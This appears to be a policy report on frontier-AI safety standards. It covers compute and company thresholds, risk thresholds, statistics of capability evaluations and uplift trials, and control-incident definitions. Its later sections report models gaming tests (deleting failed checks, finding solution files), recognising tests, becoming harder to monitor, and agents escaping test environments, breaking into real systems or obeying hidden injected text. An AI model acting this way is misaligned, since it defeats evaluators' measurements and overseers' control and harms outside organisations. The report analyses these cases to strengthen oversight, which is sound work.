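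Drafters can combine tests, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The second test would have covered models that reached the same performance with less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered a new model only if it crossed the compute threshold and its compute cost more than 100 million dollars. As computing became cheaper, the cost requirement would have excluded more and more models above the compute threshold.

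### The definitions in four laws

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but a model trained with less compute can still be classified as having systemic risk.

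California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European figure. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording almost exactly, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template.

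Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes their thresholds. The definitions don't cover companies that only use other people's models or build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A hospital that only uses a scheduling tool, for example, is not covered.

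| Law | Compute line | Other ways into coverage | Size test for the heavier duties | How the definition can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | None | The Commission can amend the compute line |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Revenue above $500 million | The Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations each year, starting by January 2027 |
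| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | None | Revenue above $500 million | The state's AI office recommends updates each year from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | None | Revenue above $500 million | The state's emergency agency recommends updates each year from 2029 |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large developers another year to publish their frameworks. According to a client alert on JD Supra, New York's earlier text also covered models made by distillation if the compute for this cost more than 5 million dollars. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's output to give it similar abilities. The amended act has no distillation clause, so a capable copy of a frontier model can fall below the act's threshold.

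### GPT-4 and Grok-3 against the two lines

Many developers don't publish their training compute, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it for several dozen models. Four of its estimates, from about mid-2025, show how differently the European and American compute thresholds work.

| Model (developer) | Estimated operations | Against 10²⁵ (EU) | Against 10²⁶ (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
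| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 times the line | About a fifth of the line |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 times the line | About two-thirds of the line |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 15 times the line | 1.5 times the line, but very uncertain |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 times the line | 4.6 times the line |

GPT-4 is above the European threshold but well below the American one. Epoch identified 33 models that probably crossed the European threshold, but among those for which it gave a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 were also above the American one. The European threshold therefore covers models that stopped being remarkable long ago. Epoch warns elsewhere that regulators who use a compute threshold must either raise it over time or deal with a large number of models.

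The estimates also show how little outsiders can verify about a model's training compute. Epoch thought Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it could be on either side of the American threshold. When a developer releases too few details, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch believed 22 further models were below the European threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. A standard with a compute threshold should therefore require developers to record the figure and how they counted it, and to show both to an assessor.

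GPT-5 is a harder case for a compute test, which would rank it below GPT-4.5, the older flagship. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because the company concentrated on post-training (the later stages, which refine a model's behaviour) and used a smaller model. Epoch's estimates put both models below the American threshold, although GPT-4.5 would be above it if its estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6.

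A model like that could leave a gap in the American laws. Its developer would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the line. But the published framework and the reports apply only to frontier models, so the company could leave a flagship just below the line out of both. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern, so the compute test may fail for one generation and work again for the next. The test is still useful as a first filter, but it is a poor guide to which of a company's models needs the closest attention.

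### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that frontier regulation should focus on large AI companies much more than on individual models or uses. They begin with the weaknesses of compute as a threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and does better when it has more time to do so. Much of that improvement comes from computing done after training, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. The three state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and later modifications, but their definitions don't mention failed runs or artificial data.

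Their deeper objection is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Risk could also come from connecting a highly skilled agent that has no information about making pathogens to a weaker model that does.

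They compare the choice with how American law treats banks and medicines. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why many financial rules apply to the institution. They consider a widely used AI system more like a bank, because its developer needs to monitor it continuously.

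Their sample definition covers anyone who spends more than 1 billion dollars a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also count work that a training-compute threshold misses. According to media reports summarised by Epoch, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and much less went to training finished models or serving customers.

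Defenders of model-based thresholds can reasonably reply that dangerous abilities don't stay with the biggest spenders for long. Epoch expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, so a company spending $100 million might soon release a model as dangerous as last year's best. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that the main purpose of early regulation is to learn about new dangers where they first appear. That answer is persuasive for a duty to report, but less so for a duty to keep a weapons-capable model from people who would misuse it.

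Spending is also hard to define. Their sample text applies to work that aims at reasoning comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition", and a cloud company could have trouble deciding which of its computer chips were for that work. A company with hundreds of models also still has to know which ones to test, so it needs some way to distinguish between them internally.

A voluntary standard can use both approaches. It could cover any organisation that either spends more than a fixed amount on general-purpose AI or has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The testing duties could then apply to any model that roughly matches the organisation's most capable one on general tests, however little compute it took to train. Under this wording, the duties would apply to GPT-5 but not to a spam filter made by the same company.

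### The parts of a risk threshold

Once a developer knows that the standard applies, it needs to know when its stronger duties begin. A usable threshold describes a threat, the capability that would make the threat worse, the measure that shows whether a model has the capability, and the safeguards that follow. In this invented example, the risk is a biological weapon:

- Threat: someone with a biology degree but no weapons experience tries to make a known dangerous virus.
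- Capability: the model gives this person substantial help that textbooks and search engines can't.
- Measure: in a controlled trial, novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in task at least twice as often as novices without it.
- Safeguards: before release, the developer blocks requests for such help and protects the weights against theft by organised criminals.

Without the measure, a developer can always deny that its model has reached the threshold. Without the safeguards, reaching it has no consequences.

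The three American states define a threat and a level of harm but leave the rest to developers. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

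The law excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Without the quoted condition, the developer of a dangerous model could claim it was harmless because models already on the market provided similar information.

### Biological weapons in the EU code and two company frameworks

The EU code requires each provider to define "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. Biological weapons are among the risks that every provider must consider, but the code doesn't set a limit for them. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be above what the provider's model has reached.

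OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar thresholds before the code was finished. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during the model's development as well. Like the exclusion in SB 53, the 2021 baseline keeps the threshold from rising as newer chatbots become available.

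Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar lower threshold, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that reached it. A model reached a higher threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes.

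Both companies were concerned about helping a similar kind of novice, and each had also defined a higher risk level, as the code requires. But neither threshold includes a number that separates "meaningful" or "significant" help from ordinary help. The two companies could reach different verdicts on equally capable models, and a customer couldn't tell from the wording which company was stricter. To apply the code's term "measurable", an assessor should ask each company which test result it treats as crossing the threshold.

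### Who should set the threshold

The American states let developers set their own thresholds. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses them, review its framework at least once a year, and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. There is a reasonable case for this, since experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities. For that reason, Schuett and colleagues would leave the details to companies under a regulator's supervision. A committee that fixed a single threshold too early could also leave every developer using the wrong one.

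But a developer that sets its own threshold can set it so high that it never expects to reach it. The laws may even encourage vagueness. New York, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Competition can also weaken a developer's commitments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A common threshold would weaken this excuse, at least among the companies that accepted the threshold.

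The standard's author could specify the threat and the level of harm, much as the state laws do, and require all four parts of a threshold. The developer would propose the measure and the safeguards, and an outside expert would review them before anyone saw the test results. This arrangement is at level 3 of the testing example, but it also lets someone other than the developer object to a limit that is too high.

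### Why numerical limits on risk are rare

The state laws specify how many injuries or how much damage make an incident catastrophic, but not how likely such an incident must be to count as a risk. Their phrase "foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Aviation has a numerical limit on probability, and some people want one for AI.

Whether a model exceeds a risk threshold can depend on how many people would try to misuse it. Suppose that 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a new model would raise that chance to 0.3%. The model would then add an average of 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. If only two people a year try, it would add one every 250 years. A limit of one additional attack per century would forbid the model in the first case and allow the same model in the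 second. Nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and estimates of how much a model would raise their chances are not much more reliable.

Setting a numerical risk threshold is also politically difficult, because whoever sets it has to state publicly how many deaths from AI are acceptable, and a legislator or a company has little to gain from that.

A numerical risk limit can still help developers decide where to set a capability threshold, as GovAI suggested in its comments on AI 800-1. If the limit is one additional attack per century and the developer assumes 20 attempts a year, the model may raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.05 percentage points. A trial with a few dozen novices could not detect such a small difference directly, so the developer would have to work out what result on an easier, harmless task corresponds to it. The developer could then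 publish its assumption of 20 attempts a year so that a security agency with better information could correct it.

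## Specifying how dangerous capabilities are measured

To apply a threshold, a developer needs a test result to compare with it. But two competent evaluators can follow the instruction to "test the system before release" and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose they want to know whether it can attack computer networks. One asks the public version 100 multiple-choice questions about network security, once each, and it refuses to answer a third of them. The other obtains a version without safeguards, gives it hacking tools and a day of computing time, and lets it try each of 20 break-ins ten times. It succeeds at least once on 13 of them. Both evaluators followed the instruction, but it didn't specify which version to test, what tasks and tools to give it, or how much computing time and how many attempts to allow, all of which affect the result.

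### Seven settings that change the result

The table shows what a requirement has to add before two evaluators would run comparable tests. The wordings in the last column are invented.

| Setting | Why it matters | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Cyber ability" can mean passing an exam or breaking into a network. | Breaking into a simulated network of ten computers without human help. |
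| Tools and effort | A model does better with software tools and more time to reason. | The tools of a professional tester, and the highest reasoning setting that users will have. |
| Safeguards | A refusal can hide what the model is able to do. | Switched off. Report any refusals that remain. |
| Attempts | A model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. | Ten attempts per task. Report the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. |
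| Human comparison | A score of 40% means little if nobody knows how people would do. | Professionals with the same tools and two working days. |
| Statistics | A small test can give a high or low score by luck. | A 95% interval, with the largest acceptable width set beforehand. |
| Report | Readers can't compare results if they don't know the settings. | Model version, all settings, all runs, and complete logs for the assessor. |

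*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice on several of these settings. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The paper uses the term "capability elicitation" for bringing out what a trained model can do, for example by rewriting the instructions or raising the reasoning effort. Without elicitation, a test may measure only how the model behaves under its default settings.

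Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the model does well on a particular set of tasks, the score partly reflects their adjustments. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Using fewer tasks in the final test makes the result less precise. With a benchmark of 200 tasks, about 50 would remain for the final test, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 if all 200 counted. The network says the recommended percentages are only a rule of thumb and that larger benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

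Tests of different models can be comparable even if the prompts differ. The International Network wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way but accepts that different models may need different prompts to show their best performance. A standard that fixed the exact prompt would be easy to audit but might underestimate any model that responds badly to that prompt. It would be better for the standard to fix the scoring and the amount of effort evaluators spend on eliciting each model's capabilities, and to require them to record each change they make.

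The rule for counting attempts can matter even more than the prompt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success each time it tries a task, and the evaluator allows ten attempts. Its average success rate is 10%, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of succeeding in most attempts is practically zero. An evaluator could honestly report any of these figures. Even the level 4 wording in the testing example allows ten attempts per task and sets a limit of 20% of tasks completed without defining "completed". The model would be below that limit if the evaluator used the average success rate, and far above it if one success in ten attempts counted as completion.

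How to score repeated attempts at a task depends on the threat. A criminal who can easily check whether an attack worked will try again if it failed, so the share of tasks solved at least once is the better measure. If every failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work or alerts the police, the average success rate across attempts better reflects the danger.

### NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks

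NIST published the initial draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes these tests as common and particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or independently evaluate AI systems.

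The draft has nine practices in three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to measure and choose suitable benchmarks. Next they design the procedure, write the code, run the test while tracking the results, and look for bugs. Finally they analyse the results statistically, share the details and data, and limit their claims to what the results support.

Some of the advice under these headings is quite concrete. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it, and should give confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores. The draft also treats internet access as an especially consequential choice, since a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

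This is close to level 3 on the four-level scale because it specifies actions to take and records to keep. But like the NIST framework, it applies to tests on any subject, so a frontier standard would have to add a list of dangers, such as the one in the draft AI 800-1. Automated benchmarks suit only some of those dangers. According to Smith, NIST considers such benchmarks less effective when the task is subjective, keeps changing or involves people working with the system. The International Network's July guidance builds on the NIST draft but doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of human uplift or how to interpret the results.

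Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes the draft for presenting the number of repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. One model can therefore fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average score fails unpredictably. The researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate aim of evaluation.

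This is clearly good advice for ordinary buyers. Poor reliability is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities than it sounds, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts. The Princeton proposal matters more for agents that act on their own. Princeton University's researchers point out that an average score gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database, so they would also report how severe the failures were.

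### No successes in ten attempts

An evaluator who runs a dangerous task ten times and sees ten failures may be tempted to report that the model can't do it. But a model with a fairly high success rate could also fail ten times in a row. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

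*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26*

The model could therefore still succeed about once in every four attempts. The same calculation gives the limits for longer tests.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a model fails every attempt in a test of 30 or more, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on its success rate, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator has brought out the model's full ability. If the instructions were poor, 299 failures may show only that the model fails with poor instructions.

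Running many attempts can be expensive. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $200 in computing (an invented figure), showing that the success rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts and cost about $60,000 for that task alone. A frontier developer can afford this more easily than a small outside evaluator, and the International Network admits that it is still unclear what evaluators with few resources should do first. Instead of setting one number of attempts for everybody, a standard could require evaluators to report the upper limit along with the result, such as "no successes in ten attempts, true rate up to 26%", so that readers are less likely to mistake the result for proof of safety.

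### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Adding a margin of error is not straightforward because a score can be used to estimate two different things. In AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, NIST separates benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions). NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, says evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean.

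Suppose a model takes a test of 100 hacking tasks several times, always solving the same 60 and always failing the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty from chance. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of what a hacker might want to do, and another sample would give a different score. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, is about 5 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70% for the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all tasks of this kind. If the developer's threshold is 65%, the model is below it on this test but may well be above it on other tasks like these.

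A standard should specify that thresholds for dangerous capabilities normally refer to generalized accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the tasks in a benchmark. Otherwise, developers could choose which measure to use. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a company that wanted to argue that its new model was no more dangerous than the last could pick the measure with the wider confidence interval.

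NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks to test a way of narrowing the interval. The method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave similar scores to simple averaging but was often more precise. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators have to disclose and check. Neither method can correct for a benchmark that includes only tasks that were easy to write and mark.

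The same analysis can show whether a model would benefit from another try. The models that NIST analysed averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. They tended to get each question about small tables of data consistently right or wrong, but their answers to the same question varied more on the set that tests whether logical arguments are valid. An attacker with unlimited attempts would gain more from an ability that varies in this way, even though the average scores are the same.

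The second draft of NIST's AI 800-1 treats a model's failure on a much easier task as some evidence that it can't manage the real misuse. This assumes that evaluators know which tasks are easier, which a later NIST result calls into question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST adds that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people, so the result doesn't refute the advice, but it is a good reason to test models on several easier tasks before concluding anything from a failure.

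### Uplift trials and the number of participants

Many thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, which a benchmark doesn't measure because it tests the model alone. To measure this uplift, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how many in each complete a task. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801, a document on such studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are due by 22 February.

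A trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 shows why the size of these studies matters. Among its 153 novices, 5.2% of those with a model (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one (about five of 76). With so few successes, the model's effect is uncertain. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the model to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would have nearly doubled the success rate.

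Researchers can calculate beforehand how many people they need. For the usual choice of 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), an approximate formula is:

*people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the success rate without the model and *p₂* the rate with it. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. With about 77 in each, the chance of detecting the same rise is about one in five. For a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the model would have to raise the rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

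The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against a very large effect for the models they used. But those models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

A standard that only tells developers to "run an uplift study" would accept a trial with 20 people, which would almost certainly be too small to show whether the model gives meaningful uplift. It would also give developers a reason to keep trials small, because a small trial is more likely to end with "no statistically significant uplift". Drafters can prevent this by requiring developers to state the smallest uplift that would matter, plan a trial with at least an 80% chance of detecting it, and publish the confidence interval for the result.

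They also have to decide how to treat an inconclusive result. One option is to compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold. In the biological weapons example above, the threshold was a doubling of the novices' success rate. A developer with the result of Hong and colleagues would be just under that threshold, but a slightly smaller trial might have produced an interval wide enough to cross it. This rule would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but the developer could avoid that by recruiting more people.

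Choosing an easier task also reduces the number of people needed. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes about 40 people in each group, compared with 430 for a doubling from 5% to 10%. But a model that helps people with an easy step may not help them with the hard ones, so a developer that chooses the easier task should have to explain how its results relate to the hard steps.

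A trial can fail even if it has enough participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes a framework based on four kinds of validity that social scientists have long used. Statistical validity includes having enough participants. Internal validity means that the model caused the difference between the groups, which is doubtful if people in the comparison group secretly used a chatbot. Construct validity means that the harmless stand-in task requires the same skills as the dangerous one. External validity concerns whether the result applies outside the trial, for example to a determined attacker who has six months to work. The framework adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

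A frontier standard needs to define the comparison group with particular care. Ordinary search engines may now show AI-written answers, so people using them today would be the wrong comparison for OpenAI's 2021 baseline or for the similar exclusion in California's law.

Commercial models can also change while a trial is running, and participants differ in how well they use them. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials and describes some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and tracking versions of the evaluation infrastructure. A standards body could help with the shared tasks, since each developer now has to design its own or borrow someone else's.

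### Saturation and errors in benchmarks

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. When the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't show which of them is more capable. In NIST's results from February, the average on the two sets of problems from BIG-Bench Hard was 83%, which leaves later models at most 17 points to gain. Once a test of dangerous capabilities is saturated, the developer can no longer tell whether its next model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the current one. A standard should therefore require a harder test once scores pass a stated level.

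OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity, which is less likely to saturate, alongside other evaluations to set shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure is better. Real text is never fully predictable, so no model will reach the perfect score of 1. But perplexity measures general ability, so it can't show whether a model is better at poetry or at designing pathogens. It also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so a standard would have to specify both.

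In a test for dangerous capabilities, errors in the answer key can make a capable model look safe. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every task scores about 90% and would never reach a threshold of 92%. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident when its correct solution was marked wrong. After the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case.

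Scores can also be too high because a model saw the answers in training. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which started on 27 July 2026, uses data that developers can't access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it begins with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. None of these tests covers weapons or cyberattacks, but withholding the data would suit tests that do. Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, so the body that holds them needs independent reviewers.

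### Models that cheat on a test or recognise it

A model can raise its score on a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. The International Network lists examples such as searching for the answers online, deleting the checks that a program failed, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, with the help of AI tools, and expects cheating to become a more important issue as models get better at solving problems. Evaluators have to interpret such behaviour with care in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model that breaks out of its test environment to get the answers hasn't shown the intended skill but may have shown a more worrying one.

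Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and they sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they seem to be in one. The International Network asks evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they might affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. If that continues, the absence of such remarks will become weaker evidence that a model did not recognise the test.

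Nobody knows how to prove that a model didn't recognise a test, but a standard can require realistic tasks and a second run with the obvious signs of a test removed. If the two scores differ sharply, the developer shouldn't rely on the lower one.

### Tasks longer than the test

Some misuse would take an expert weeks or months, and few evaluators can run a test that long many times. Evaluators usually test the steps separately instead. Small errors in the measured success rate for each step then produce large errors in the estimate for the whole task. A model with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps completes the whole task 36% of the time, while one with a 99% chance completes it 82% of the time. Evaluators need about 300 error-free attempts at a step to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99%.

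This estimate assumes that one failed step ends the project. A model will do much better than estimated if it notices and corrects its mistakes, and worse if it loses track of its plan after two weeks. Tests of single steps can't measure either effect. A developer that relies on them should therefore state the longest task it has tested from start to finish, and an assessor should treat a good safety result as evidence only about tasks of roughly that length.

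### Whether measurement is ready for a standard

These problems have led some people to conclude that it is too early to standardise capability evaluations. NIST has also been cautious. In the outline for its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, it put specific test methods in an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity". In a list of open questions, NIST also observes that some published benchmark results omit error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant human comparison. Making one of today's tests compulsory would encourage the box-ticking that comes with very specific rules, and buyers might trust a pass long after the test had stopped being useful.

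That is a strong argument against naming a test and a pass mark, but a much weaker one against rules on reporting. A standard can require developers to disclose how many attempts they allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and how uncertain the result is, even if experts disagree about the best test of hacking ability. These rules would still make sense for future tests. They would also speed up the science, because researchers could compare results from different companies and find out which tests predict real incidents.

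Even under reporting rules, a developer can describe a weak test in full detail, or run five tests and report only the most flattering result. Preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before they start, makes such selective reporting harder, and the International Network considers it best practice. Publishing a complete report can also be dangerous if the logs contain working instructions for an attack, so an assessor may have to see details that are withheld from the public.

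Weak tests are harder to prevent through disclosure alone, so a standard should also require a minimum precision, testing with safeguards switched off, and an outside evaluator who is free to add tests. All three are possible with today's methods. They would have shown that the multiple-choice test at the start of this section was inadequate, without anyone having to decide which 20 break-ins a test should include.

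## Specifying safeguards, security and incident response

A serious capability evaluation gives a model hacking tools and switches off its safeguards, so the test itself can do harm. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. An executive of the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that there were roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

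General standards usually require some version of "ensure meaningful human oversight". A developer could claim to meet this by giving one employee a dashboard and a stop button, even if the agents keep running overnight after that employee has gone home. To object, an assessor would need the standard to specify who may stop an agent, what the agent may access, what records the operator keeps, what triggers a shutdown, and what the operator must show before work resumes. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 cover much of this.

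### Control incidents and near-misses

In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an event is a control incident if it meets four conditions:

- One or more AI agents take a significant action.
- Nobody instructed the action, neither the operator nor an attacker.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or only implicit.
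- The operator had imposed that measure to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The agencies contrast this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in federal law, which covers events that endanger information or information systems without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. A system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as these invented cases show.

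| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent testing a copied network gets out and enters another company's server. | Yes | Yes, for the other company |
| An agent with a valid company card buys computing time that nobody asked for. | Yes, if the purchase is significant | Doubtful. Nobody's system came under attack, though the purchase may break an acceptable-use policy. |
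| Hidden text on a web page tells an agent to email a customer file to a stranger, and it does. | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| An agent finds a route out of its test environment, but a monitor stops it before it uses the route. | Near-miss | Possibly, because the legal definition includes imminent threats |

The purchase shows why the agencies wanted a new term. The agent had permission to use the card, so a security team looking for intruders would find none. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest of industry comments, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST in March that the existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

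TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion of hidden text a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense when investigators sort events by cause, because hidden instructions need a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But an operator who sees a customer file being sent outside the organisation can't yet know which has happened. A standard should therefore require the same immediate response to both and leave the classification until afterwards.

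The terms "significant" and "implicit" will also cause disputes. If a developer never told an agent not to contact strangers, assessors may disagree about whether an implicit limit existed. The agencies reduce the problem by advising operators to tell each agent its task, limits and any rules of engagement. If the operator keeps a record of those instructions, an assessor can compare the agent's actions with them.

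### Grading the ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. National Law Review summarises the later stages in some detail, and The Vanguard USA adds the events that should lead to a shutdown. The table sorts their content by how easily an assessor could check it.

| Stage and practices | Checkable as written | Still a principle | Number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
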